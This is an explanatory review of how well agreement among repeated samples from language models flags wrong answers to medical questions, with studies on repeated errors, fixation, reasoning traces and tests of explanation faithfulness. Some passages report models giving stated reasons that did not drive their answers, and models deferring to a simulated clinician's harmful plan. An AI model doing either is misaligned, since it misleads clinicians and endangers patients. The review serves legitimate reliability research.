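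Farquhar, one of the developers, acknowledged the method's main gap when the University of Oxford (2024) announced the work: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

An early comparison, also from 2024, tested models up to GPT-4 and Llama 3 on open-ended questions about diagnosis and treatment. Agreement among 15 samples generally predicted errors better than the model's stated confidence or the probabilities of its tokens. With GPT-4, the best agreement measure had an AUROC of 0.79 for diagnosis and 0.71 for treatment. The AUROC may be lower for treatment because several treatments can be partly right, so a model may vary between them without making a clear mistake. All these models are now obsolete, and the study matters mainly as the origin of a method that people still use.

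### Voting against disagreement on medical questions

Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues (2026) directly compared the two uses of repeated samples in *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering*. They registered their plan in advance, which limits the scope for picking a favourable analysis afterwards. They tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, on local computers. The five datasets were LongHealth (questions about long patient records), BioASQ (biomedical questions), PubMedQA (questions about research abstracts), MedHallu (recognising fabricated medical answers) and emergency department records from MIMIC-IV-ED, for which the models had to predict the patient's disposition, such as admission or discharge.

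The study first tested whether more deliberate prompting prevents errors. It covered 12 techniques, from a direct answer to several rounds of checking, with ten random seeds for each combination of technique, model and dataset. Accuracy was significantly higher than the baseline in 52 of 176 comparisons on the four main models and significantly lower in 54. The best technique raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. Techniques that made the model check its work several times lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on average.

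The researchers then had the models answer each question ten more times without special prompting. Voting over the ten samples changed accuracy by only 0.15 points, but the entropy of the answers, which voting does not use, gave some warning of errors.

| Dataset | AUROC for detecting wrong answers (95% interval) | Gain in accuracy from answering only the more certain half |
|---|---|---|
| LongHealth | 0.73 (0.70–0.75) | 10.2 points |
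| BioASQ | 0.69 (0.65–0.72) | 10.3 points |
| PubMedQA | 0.58 (0.56–0.60) | 4.9 points |
| Emergency department disposition | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 4.3 points |

Ten samples per question can help detect errors even when voting over them doesn't improve accuracy. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, and always gives the same wrong answer when it is wrong. A single sample per question gets one of the two right on average. A vote over many samples also gets one right, because it will almost always get the first question right and the second wrong. Voting helps only if questions of the first kind outnumber those of the second. But the samples disagree on both questions, so a disagreement check would flag both as less certain than a question the model always answers the same way.

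Disagreement between samples detects errors better when wrong answers vary more than right ones. On LongHealth, average self-agreement was 0.94 for right answers and 0.77 for wrong ones. For predictions of emergency department disposition, the averages were 0.83 and 0.79. In a typical set of ten disposition samples, about two would therefore differ from the model's prediction whether it was right or wrong, so a user could hardly tell which it was. Eryılmaz and colleagues conclude that the method detects arbitrary errors but misses those that a model reproduces with confidence.

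Better grouping would probably not close the gap. Grouping free-text answers by entailment gave an AUROC of 0.692, compared with 0.686 for fixed rules. The choice of model and questions has a larger effect. With the same number of samples, both reasoning models that Testoni and Calixto tested scored above 0.8.

### Abstaining when the answers disagree

The last column of the table shows the effect of abstaining, which means withholding an answer and leaving the question to a clinician. Abstaining on the less certain half of the questions raised accuracy on the rest in all four datasets, and raised it more than abstaining on a random half did.

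The system also withholds many right answers. Suppose a model gets 70% of the questions right overall. With a gain of 10.2 points, it would be right on 80.2% of the half it answers, and so would have been right on 59.8% of the half it withholds. With the 4.3-point gain from the emergency department data, it would be right on 74.3% of the answered half and 65.7% of the withheld half. A department would then lose half of the model's answers for a modest gain in accuracy, and about one in four of the answers it kept would still be wrong.

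Withholding half of the answers is arbitrary. A hospital could instead set the highest error rate it will accept and look for a threshold that meets it. Wang, Wang and Yang do this with a statistical test on questions whose answers are known. Suppose the limit is 15% and a threshold lets through the model's answers to 100 of these questions, five of them wrong. If the true error rate were 15%, the chance of five or fewer errors would be only about 0.2%, so the threshold passes. The test has to be stricter if the hospital tries several thresholds. The guarantee no longer holds if new patients differ from those in the test set, as they might after a change in referral patterns.

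### Newer models

The medical tests of disagreement described above used small or open models, except for the 2024 comparison, which included GPT-4. Tests of leading commercial models on medical questions have mostly measured how often a model gives the same answer when asked again, without calculating how well a change of answer predicts an error.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared two rounds of model replies to questions about respiratory health. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* asked models three times for a recommendation on each of 60 ethics cases. In *ClinSeekAgent*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol five times on tasks drawn from hospital records, such as predicting a patient's next diagnoses or whether the patient would die.

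| Model | Task | Runs | Share of questions with a consistent answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | Respiratory questions | 2 | 94.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Respiratory questions | 2 | 89.3% |
| Grok 4.1 | Respiratory questions | 2 | 84.7% |
| GPT-5 | Ethics cases | 3 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Ethics cases | 3 | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | Ethics cases | 3 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Text-only record tasks, evidence supplied | 5 | 74.9% |
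| GPT-5.6 Sol | Text-only record tasks, model searches the record | 5 | 70.8% |

Inconsistent replies can matter clinically. Grok 4.1 contradicted its own recommendation in five of 150 pairs of replies and made a major change to its advice on urgency in eight. ChatGPT-5.5 did so in one pair and two pairs, respectively. But even a perfect consistency score does not show that a model's advice is good. Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, was as stable on the ethics cases as Claude Sonnet 4.5. The five models tested on those cases agreed with each other only moderately (kappa 0.55), so at least some of their stable recommendations conflicted.

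The GPT-5.6 Sol results give a rough upper limit on the accuracy of unanimous answers. Wu and colleagues scored answers by F1, which runs from 0 to 100, rewarding correct items and penalising wrong ones. With the evidence supplied, the average over all questions and runs was 57.4. The model gave identical answers on 74.9% of questions, and these could have averaged at most about 77, even if every inconsistent answer had scored zero. When the model searched the record itself, the equivalent limit was about 84. The true averages are probably lower, because some inconsistent answers must have earned credit. A low score does not prove that the reasoning was bad, because the model had to predict what happened next to a patient, which even sound reasoning may not reveal.

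The same experiment shows that measured disagreement depends on how answers are grouped. When GPT-5.6 Sol was given the evidence on tasks that also involved chest X-rays, its five answers all matched in 41.6% of cases, but their scores all matched in 73.4%. Much of the apparent disagreement came from different names for the same findings.

Newer models are not always more consistent. *Comparative performance of GPT-4, GPT-o3, GPT-5, Gemini-3-Flash, and DeepSeek-R1* used kappa to measure agreement across three runs on ophthalmology questions. Kappa was 0.966 for OpenAI's o3 but 0.668 for its successor, GPT-5. Across all five models, kappa fell from 0.885 on the easiest questions to 0.801 on the hardest, which suggests that disagreement is a partial guide to difficulty.

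Outside medicine, Ding tested whether answers with high agreement are correct, using GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Ding counted agreement as high if at least 80% of the samples matched.

| Model | Accuracy of the majority answer, all questions | Accuracy when agreement was high |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58% | 64% |

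High agreement was a useful sign of a correct answer for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but almost useless for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, so low agreement could flag only a few. The Claude results come from 48 questions sampled ten times each, and some GPQA questions may have faulty answer keys. An accuracy of 58% is also low for a leading 2026 model on this benchmark, so the set-up may explain some of the errors. These error rates are not an estimate of how often unanimous clinical answers are wrong.

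Part of the agreement also came from the order of the options rather than the science. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content on only 56% of the questions. A model that favours particular positions in a list can seem confident in a diagnosis simply because the options stay in the same order. Anyone who samples a model on multiple-choice vignettes should therefore shuffle the options between samples.

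When a model is nearly always right, voting can raise its accuracy only slightly, but it can still remove a large share of the remaining errors. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that voting over five samples per question raised GPT-5's accuracy from 97.3% to 99.0% on 1,037 questions from the American law school entrance test. The paper calls this gain negligible, yet voting corrected 18 of about 28 errors and introduced none. Most of the remaining errors were the same in all five samples. In a task closer to medicine, *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health* found that voting over five runs had little effect on how well GPT-5-mini judged the reliability of published studies. The five ratings matched exactly in only 62% of cases, so a lack of disagreement can't explain the result.

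### The same answer for different reasons

These scores use only the final answers. Seven of the ten replies diagnosed appendicitis. Suppose that three of those seven relied on the false rule that a negative pregnancy test excludes every gynaecological cause, and that the other four weighed the evidence properly. Self-agreement would still be 0.7 and the entropy 0.80. If all ten replies named appendicitis because of the false rule, the entropy would be zero.

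Voting ignores the reasoning by design, and researchers disagree about what variety in the reasoning means. Wang, Wei and colleagues find it reassuring, comparing it to a person who becomes more confident after reaching one answer by several routes. Wang, Wang and Yang argue that when a model's answers are unanimous, varied reasoning suggests a misconception. They expect a model with the relevant knowledge to cite the same mechanism each time, and a model repeating a misconception to make up a new justification in each sample because it has no real mechanism to cite.

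The researchers tested this on 746 MedQA questions to which Qwen3-8B had given the same answer in all eight samples. A program extracted the concluding claim from each explanation, and a small model trained to recognise entailment estimated how likely each claim was to imply each of the others. The researchers scored each pair of explanations by the lower of its two probabilities, so a pair scored well only if each claim probably implied the other. They then averaged the scores over all 28 pairs and treated a low average as suspicious.

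The AUROC was 0.587 on MedQA and 0.613 on a second set of medical questions. This slightly supports their view, since any score based on the answers alone would have an AUROC of 0.5 on these questions. The measure may be too crude to provide stronger support. It compares only the explanations' conclusions, because the full texts were too long for the entailment model and shared so much vocabulary that they looked alike even when their logic differed. Two explanations could therefore count as agreeing even if they reached the same conclusion through different false steps.

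Farquhar and colleagues developed a way to check individual statements in a longer text and tested it on biographies written by GPT-4. They split each biography into factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. They treated a claim as suspect if its answers varied in meaning. For the gastroenteritis reply, one such question would be whether a temperature below 38 °C excludes appendicitis. If the model answered "no" in some samples, the method would flag the false step even though the diagnosis never changed. The biographies contained only 150 claims, all about people, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work on clinical explanations.

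High self-agreement may even go with less faithful explanations. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found a rank correlation of −0.47 across six models between how consistently a model answered a clinical question and how faithful its stated reasons were. A model that relies on a shortcut can give a stable answer and justify it with reasons that played no part in producing it.

### What sampling costs

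Ten samples cost about ten times as much as one, and a reasoning model has to write a full trace each time. Running the samples in parallel saves time but no money. Wang, Wang and Yang's system took a median of 72 seconds to generate the answers for each MedQA question, even with a model as small as Qwen3-8B. Free-text answers must also be grouped by meaning. Farquhar and colleagues' procedure requires 18 entailment judgements for ten answers that all mean the same, and can require 90 for ten that all differ. Yarin Gal, the study's senior author, told the University of Oxford that this was "a small price to pay" where reliability matters.

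A system can save money by sampling in stages and stopping once the answers agree. In a simulation on stored samples, Ding found that such a rule needed an average of 19.8 samples instead of 50, with no loss of accuracy in the majority answer. The rule stops earliest when the first few answers match, including on questions where the model makes the same mistake every time. It therefore draws the fewest samples for the errors that sampling is least able to find.

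## Errors the model repeats in every sample

A repeated error, which researchers usually call a self-consistent error, is a wrong answer that a model gives in every sample. A variable error changes between samples or appears in only some of them, with the others correct. If all ten replies about the young woman with abdominal pain diagnosed gastroenteritis, self-agreement would be 1 and semantic entropy 0, the same as if all ten had diagnosed appendicitis.

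### Why measures of spread cannot find them

Self-agreement, entropy and similar scores depend only on how many samples fall into each group. If a model gives the same answer in all ten samples, they form one group of ten and get the same score whether the answer is right or wrong. Any threshold therefore flags both cases or neither. Drawing 90 more samples helps only if at least one of them contains a different answer.

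Among unanimous answers, the AUROC is therefore exactly 0.5, because every pair of a right and a wrong answer is a tie. It is usually lower when the comparison includes all the right answers. These scores treat agreement as reassuring, so a repeated error gets the lowest possible suspicion. It ties with the right answers that are unanimous and ranks below those that are not. If *u* is the unanimous share of the right answers, then

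AUROC for repeated errors = *u* / 2.

AUROC compares a random wrong answer with a random right one. If *r* is the share of wrong answers that are repeated errors, the random wrong answer is a repeated error with probability *r* and a variable one with probability 1 − *r*. So

overall AUROC = (1 − *r*) × AUROC for variable errors + *r* × AUROC for repeated errors,

as long as both parts use the same right answers. The first AUROC can't exceed 1 and the second can't exceed 0.5, so the total can't exceed 1 − *r*/2. If half of a model's errors are repeated, no measure of spread can score above 0.75.

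In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested semantic entropy separately on errors that vary between samples and errors that repeat. When Llama 3.1 8B answered school science questions, the AUROC was 0.882 for variable errors and 0.461 for repeated ones, so the overall AUROC depends on the mix of the two.

| Assumed share of errors that are repeated | Overall AUROC |
|---|---|
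| 0% | 0.88 |
| 20% | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 80% | 0.55 |
| 100% | 0.46 |

The same method can therefore score well on one model and poorly on another, even if it detects each kind of error equally well in both. Suppose a model makes 200 variable errors and 50 repeated ones, and its successor makes 50 of each. The successor is much more accurate, but the AUROC of semantic entropy falls from 0.80 to 0.67.

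### The evidence from trivia and school science

Tan and colleagues took the model's answer at a temperature of zero, where it always picks the most probable token. If that answer was wrong, they drew 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5. They counted the error as repeated only if all 16 answers entailed each other, and as variable otherwise. Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, judged which answers were right, and people disagreed with one of 300 judgments.

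Whether an error repeats in every sample depends partly on chance, because a wrong answer that a model gives 95% of the time will appear in all 15 samples in only about 46% of trials.

The researchers counted both kinds of error in nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Variable errors fell sharply with model size, but repeated errors stayed about level or rose slightly.

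They then tested four kinds of detector on four models. The first averages the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer. The second prompts the model to say whether its answer is true and uses the probability of "true" as the model's confidence. The third is semantic entropy, which is computed from ten samples and is the only one of the four that can work from text alone. The fourth is a probe, a small neural network trained to recognise errors from the model's hidden states, which are the numbers the model computes as it processes text.

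| Detector, for Llama 3.1 8B on school science | AUROC, variable errors | AUROC, repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.819 | 0.633 |
| Model's rating of its own answer | 0.763 | 0.625 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.882 | 0.461 |
| Probe trained on trivia | 0.908 | 0.729 |
| Probe trained on school science | 0.925 | 0.792 |
| Trivia probe plus a second model | 0.939 | 0.829 |
| School science probe plus a second model | 0.941 | 0.866 |

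Every detector did worse on repeated errors than on variable ones, and semantic entropy's performance fell the most. Across all four models and both sets of questions, its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for variable errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 for repeated ones. Two of the eight values for repeated errors were slightly above 0.5, which would be impossible for a score based only on group sizes if it were computed from the same samples used to define repeated errors. The score used ten samples and the definition used 15, which may explain those two values.

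The last two rows of the table use what the researchers call a cross-model probe. They noticed that models seldom share repeated errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a repeated error. The method passes the first model's answer through a second model, trains a probe on the second model's hidden states, and takes a weighted average of the two probes' scores. The second model only has to read the answer once, so this takes much less compute than drawing ten samples.

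A probe on a large second model detected repeated errors almost as well alone as when combined with the original model's probe. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B, the model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825 on repeated errors. A probe on Llama 3.1 70B had 0.874, and combining the two raised this only to 0.879. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best weighting gave the first model's hidden states no weight. The larger models may simply have been able to answer more of the questions. But adding either of two 3-billion-parameter models also helped, raising the AUROC to 0.836 and 0.845, although neither did as well alone as the original probe. Different models therefore do seem to hold some complementary information.

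All of these questions were trivia or school science with short factual answers, and the models date from 2024. The study doesn't show how often repeated errors occur in clinical reasoning, or whether two models would share so few of them. They may share more, since *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that different model families made identical errors on the hardest questions.

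### Repeated errors on medical questions

The direct logical argument applies to any subject, but its importance in medicine depends on how many unanimous answers are wrong. Wang, Wang and Yang measured this with eight samples per question from Qwen3-8B. *Performance of the Large Language Models* reports on several models that each attempted questions from the Chinese nurse licensing exam twice.

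| Model | Questions | Samples | Questions with a unanimous answer | Unanimous answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | MedQA | 8 | 59% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | MMLU-Pro, medicine | 8 | 59% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | MedMCQA | 8 | 55% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | MedXpertQA | 8 | 29% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4o | Nurse licensing exam | 2 | 70% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Nurse licensing exam | 2 | 87% | 7% |

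Qwen3-8B did little better than guessing on MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions. Even so, it gave the same answer eight times on 29% of the questions, and about four in five of those answers were wrong. Unanimous answers are therefore least reliable on the questions where users most need a warning. A model trained for medical reasoning, HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, did better on MedQA, where 6.2% of its unanimous answers were wrong. The figures for the nurse exam are harder to interpret because two matching answers are weak evidence that a third would match.

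Outside medicine, *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets nearly half of the fully agreeing sets of samples were wrong.

A system can also be designed to produce unanimity. Wang, Wang and Yang tested one that, when the model's eight answers differ, shows the model its earlier answers and tells it to reduce the disagreement. The process stops when all eight match or after eight rounds. The error rate was 13.4% when the answers matched at once and 58.2% when the process ended in the fourth round. By then nearly every question had full agreement, so agreement in the final round had an AUROC of only 0.512. Users who are shown that all eight answers agree therefore need to know whether the samples were independent.

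Rewording the prompt does not always correct a repeated error. According to *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), Gemma 2 chose the same wrong option under all five prompt styles on 77 of 200 MedQA questions. Switching languages corrected one repeated error in *Performance of large language models in neonatal resuscitation assessments versus healthcare providers*. DeepSeek was wrong about the volume of fluid to flush through after a newborn's dose of epinephrine in all three English runs, but right in all three Chinese runs. Three more runs in English would probably not have exposed the mistake.

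A model's wrong answers can be about as repeatable as its right ones, even when neither kind is the same in every sample. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* examined ChatGPT-4's diagnoses of exam cases under five prompts. Under four of them, repeatability did not differ significantly between right and wrong diagnoses. This model is now obsolete, and a non-significant result does not prove there was no difference.

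### Misconceptions from training

One proposed cause is that the model has learned something false. Kalai and colleagues point out that any large body of training text contains errors and half-truths. If many documents repeat the same false claim about a drug, a model may learn it as firmly as a true one. A model that has learned nothing useful about a fact has to guess, which can produce variable errors. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the same date three times, it gave three different wrong answers.

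Tan and colleagues suggest that repeated errors may come from misconceptions in the training text or from biases introduced by later training, but they did not test either explanation. Model families learn from much of the same public text, so a widespread misconception should affect several of them. Their 9.6% overlap is therefore some evidence that misconceptions in the text are not the complete explanation. The identical errors in medical genetics fit the misconception explanation better, but those were multiple-choice questions, with so few options that two wrong models could pick the same one by chance.

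Later training can affect whether a model repeats an error. In an example from *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026), Llama3-8B and Llama3-8B-Instruct make the same mistake on a medical question, but only Llama3-8B-Instruct gives the same wrong answer however the prompt is phrased. Llama3-8B-Instruct is Llama3-8B with further training to follow instructions, so both began with the same training text. A small model can also acquire repeated errors from a larger one. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* warns that a small model trained on a larger model's output may copy its habits, such as a preference for options in certain positions.

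### Fixation on familiar patterns

A model can also repeat an error when its medical knowledge is accurate, by applying a usually sound rule to a case that only resembles the usual one. Psychologists call it the Einstellung effect when a person keeps using a familiar method on a problem that requires a different one.

Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, wrote 100 multiple-choice questions, called mARC-QA, to provoke this effect in language models. One question describes a patient who takes an anticoagulant, a drug that medical texts often mention with bleeding in the brain. But this patient has no brain, so they cannot have such a bleed. Other questions place a test result near a familiar treatment threshold, then add context that makes the threshold irrelevant. In 53% of the questions,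 one option is to seek more information. For each question, at least two of three physicians had to agree that a medical graduate could reasonably answer it.

Five physicians averaged 66%, while the best models were DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50%, and o1 at 48%. In a question about measuring blood pressure in an amputated limb, o1 followed the usual advice to recheck a doubtful reading and invented a special cuff for the forehead. DeepSeek-R1 also reasoned that blood pressure could be measured at the forehead.

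The researchers ran each model 15 times, changing the patient's age by up to ten days between runs. These changes were clinically unimportant but could alter the output. The researchers used agreement among the runs as a measure of confidence and compared it with accuracy using the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). An answer that is wrong in all 15 runs has a confidence of 1 and an outcome of 0, so it gets the maximum penalty. Even the best models were overconfident by this measure, and smaller models were more overconfident.

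Of the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong, DeepSeek-R1 answered nine correctly in at least 11 of 15 runs and eight incorrectly in at least 11. Its results were more mixed on the other three. Its errors on these 20 questions were mostly stable, although the wrong runs may not all have chosen the same wrong option.

These results show that stable errors exist, but not how common they are in practice. Kim and colleagues designed the questions to make models fail, and say that clinicians are unlikely to meet such cases. The models tested date from around the end of 2024.

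Fixation also occurs in a newer model. *MedEinst* (2026) analysed failures by GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B on cases where a key finding should separate the right diagnosis from a tempting wrong one. Some explanations never mentioned the finding. In others, the model mentioned it but still chose the most likely diagnosis without trying to rule that diagnosis out. Advanced models such as GPT-5 also invented mechanisms that made the finding fit the wrong diagnosis. These explanations can be especially hard to catch because they appear to account for all the evidence.

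Models also made stable errors on Jullien and colleagues' clinical trial problems, failing despite having the relevant knowledge. The task was to determine whether a statement followed from a text, contradicted it or did neither. The researchers measured how well a model's ten replies to each problem agreed with one another.

| Reasoning problem | Average accuracy | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
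| Does a trial result show that the drug works? | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| Do the drug, dose and patient fit together? | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| Does the evidence support the stated diagnosis? | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| How serious is the risk to the patient? | 0.09 | 0.85 |

These accuracies are averages of the paper's results for each model and prompt, and their overall mean is 0.21, slightly below the 0.25 the paper reports. For comparison, ten random choices among three labels would average about 0.49 agreement. On the drug and dose problems, only about one reply in 20 was right, so nearly all the agreement was on a wrong label, which voting would have confirmed.

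Jullien and colleagues attribute the errors to shortcuts. One is trusting a clinician over the evidence. In one problem, a woman has fever, pain in her side and a urine culture positive for *E. coli*, but her physician blames a pulled muscle. One reply acknowledged that the objective evidence supported an infection, yet rejected the diagnosis because the physician disagreed. Another shortcut is treating the most frequent side effect as the greatest risk, so that injection site pain in 20 of 70 patients is ranked as a greater risk than heart attacks in three.

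Many of these errors would still count as variable under Tan and colleagues' definition. For example, the replies to the metformin problem included both the right label and a wrong one. The answer key is also questionable in places. Under the key, a trial without a comparison group contradicts the claim that a drug works, but the paper elsewhere describes "neutral" as the correct label. A model that always answered "neutral" would count as consistently wrong for a defensible answer.

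### Misleading framing

All samples share the same prompt. If the prompt contains a misleading suggestion, sampling again changes the model's random choices but leaves the suggestion in place. A model that usually reasons well can then make the same mistake repeatedly.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested language models on 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They used eight models in 21 configurations, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In one condition, the prompt included the reasoning of a simulated clinician who had missed the correct diagnosis and proposed harmful next steps. The researchers instructed the model to analyze the case itself. They ran every case 20 times, and clinicians rated how much harm each step could do.

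| Potential harm of the step | Steps repeated in at least one of 20 runs | Steps repeated in more than half of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

A filter that keeps only steps found in more than half of the runs would reduce the values in the first column to those in the second. This is a benefit of repeated sampling, although the filter also removed a moderate share of the helpful steps, 20.5% when the simulated clinician was an expert. For ten of the 21 configurations, it removed every potentially fatal step.

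Models differ widely in ways the averages don't show. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal steps at least once and 29.6% in more than half of its runs. For Llama 3.3 70B the figures were 77.8% and 33.3%. These percentages are consistent with a total of only 27 steps, so GPT-4o's 29.6% would be eight steps. These eight didn't necessarily recur in every run, but a majority vote would still pass them all on to the clinician with apparent support from the model.

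Including the clinician's reasoning in the prompt raised GPT-4o's overlap with the harmful steps by 34.2 percentage points compared with runs that lacked it, but raised Gemini 3 Pro's by no more than about half a point. Lopez and colleagues told GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash that the clinician was inexperienced, added a statement that the clinician was unsure, or did both. On average, these changes cut the share of moderately harmful steps repeated in more than half of the runs from 24.2% to 1.2%, but the share for potentially fatal steps hardly changed, from 3.7% to 2.9%.

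In practice, nobody may know that the clinician's view is wrong. A hospital could ask the model for its own diagnosis before adding the clinician's reasoning, as the researchers recommend for models that tend to conform. If the hospital draws all the samples after adding that reasoning, their agreement mainly measures how reliably the model follows the clinician.

### Reasoning models make fewer errors, but more similar ones

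Writing out a reasoning trace may make a model's errors more alike. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which can answer with or without a trace. Comparing the same model with and without a trace rules out differences in size and training as explanations. Althoubi sampled eight answers per question on five sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions.

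Althoubi's main measure is the chance that two wrong samples for the same question match. Suppose that, of eight replies about the young woman, two correctly name appendicitis, four name a twisted ovary and two name gastroenteritis. The six wrong replies form 15 pairs, of which seven match (six for the ovary and one for gastroenteritis), so the measure is 7/15, or about 0.47. Turning reasoning on raised this chance in all ten comparisons. For Qwen3-32B on GPQA, it rose from 0.609 to 0.744.

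Reasoning also made the models wrong less often. The average share of questions with fewer than half of the samples right fell from 37% to 14%, which could have left a harder and unrepresentative set of errors. But the result was the same in all nine comparisons that had enough questions on which the model made errors both with and without reasoning.

A change that leaves fewer errors to catch helps the user overall, but the remaining errors are harder to catch by sampling. On four of the five question sets combined, self-agreement predicted whether Qwen3-8B's answers were correct less well with reasoning on (AUROC 0.805) than with it off (0.869). The difference was not consistent across sets, and none of the questions tested clinical decisions, so a study of 2026 reasoning models on medical vignettes is still needed.

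### An invented triage example

Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 messages from patients and uses a model to decide whether each patient should stay at home, book an appointment or go to hospital. The clinic draws ten samples per message and uses the most common answer, which is right for 850 messages and wrong for 150. Of the 150 wrong answers, 60 appear in all ten samples and 90 appear in only some. The clinic could send every answer, or send only those that enough samples agree on and pass the other messages to a nurse.

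| Rule for sending an answer | Answers sent | Variable errors sent | Repeated errors sent | Error rate | Share of errors that are repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send all | 1,000 | 90 | 60 | 15.0% | 40% |
| At least 8 of 10 samples agree | 870 | 20 | 60 | 9.2% | 75% |
| All 10 samples agree | 740 | 0 | 60 | 8.1% | 100% |

The middle rule makes good use of the nurse's time, since 130 messages let the nurse correct 70 errors. Requiring all ten samples to agree sends the nurse another 130 messages but catches only 20 more errors. This is the strictest possible rule, and 60 patients still get wrong advice. The final error rate of 8.1% lies between the rates for unanimous MedQA answers from HuatuoGPT-o1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

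Suppose the clinic installs a better model that makes 30 variable errors and the same 60 repeated ones. The error rate before filtering drops from 15% to 9%, but requiring unanimity now catches only a third of the errors, down from 60%.

If the nurse sees only the messages on which the samples disagree, she will miss all 60 repeated errors. To find any of them, someone would also have to check a random selection of the original model's 740 unanimous answers. In a selection of 50, about four would be wrong.

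## Altering the case to test the stated reasons

Sampling a model again on the same question does not reveal an error that appears in every sample. An investigator can instead edit the vignette and check whether the answer changes. Some edits should make no difference, while others should change the answer if the explanation gives the real reasons for it.

| Edit | Example, for the young woman with abdominal pain | Expected result |
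|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Her tummy has hurt on the lower right for ten hours" | Same diagnosis |
| Irrelevant addition | She has just bought a bicycle | Same diagnosis |
| Reordered options | Appendicitis moves from option A to option D | Same diagnosis, new letter |
| Deletion of a cited finding | The vignette no longer mentions the vomiting | A different or less frequent diagnosis, if the vomiting mattered |
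| Removal of the correct option | "None of the above" replaces appendicitis | "None of the above" |
| Changed finding | The pregnancy test is positive | Ectopic pregnancy becomes the main concern |

### Deleting the concepts a model cites

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* used a deletion test to find that more consistent answers come with less faithful reasons. The researchers gave 150 MedQA questions to six models: GPT-4o-mini, GLM-4.7-Flash, MiniMax-M2.5, MedGemma-27B, OpenBioLLM-8B and a 32-billion-parameter relative of DeepSeek-R1. Each reply contained reasoning, a short list of key clinical concepts, an answer and a confidence level. The researchers ran every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7 and calculated three scores.

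The Explanation Stability Index measures how similar the ten explanations are. A program turns each explanation into a vector *e*ᵢ, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averages the cosine similarity over all 45 pairs:

ESI = [2 / *n*(*n* − 1)] Σ cos(*e*ᵢ, *e*ⱼ), summed over pairs with *i* < *j*, where *n* = 10.

The Causal Faithfulness Score is the share of cited concepts whose deletion changes the answer. If *C* is the set of cited concepts, *A*(*q*) the answer to question *q*, and *A*(*q* ∖ *c*) the answer once the question no longer mentions concept *c*, then

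CFS = (number of concepts *c* in *C* with *A*(*q* ∖ *c*) ≠ *A*(*q*)) / (number of concepts in *C*).

The Perturbation Stability Score is the share of paraphrases that leave the answer unchanged:

PSS = (number of paraphrases with the original answer) / 3.

GPT-4o-mini wrote the three paraphrases of each question, although it was also one of the models under test.

The paper works through one case with GPT-4o-mini, that of a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single great vessel leaving her heart. Her mother took lithium during the pregnancy and has a history of alcohol use disorder. When asked what further evaluation would most likely show, the model chose low parathyroid hormone, citing DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder that can affect the heart, the palate and the parathyroid glands.

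| Concept the model cited | Answer after its deletion | Researchers' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Congenital dysmorphic features (jaw and palate) | Unchanged | Unused |
| Cardiac anomalies | Changed to a sign of blocked bowel | Causal |
| Maternal substance use | Unchanged | Unused |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Changed | Causal |
| Hypoparathyroidism | Changed | Causal |

Three of the five deletions changed the answer, so the score is 0.60. But DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism are the model's own conclusions, and neither appears among the findings printed in the paper. If there was nothing to delete, the question stayed the same and the answer changed by chance, but if the researchers deleted the option about parathyroid hormone, they removed the answer itself.

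The conclusion about the jaw and palate is also doubtful. This heart defect suggests DiGeorge syndrome even without those two findings, so a good doctor could cite all three and still reach the same diagnosis from the heart defect alone.

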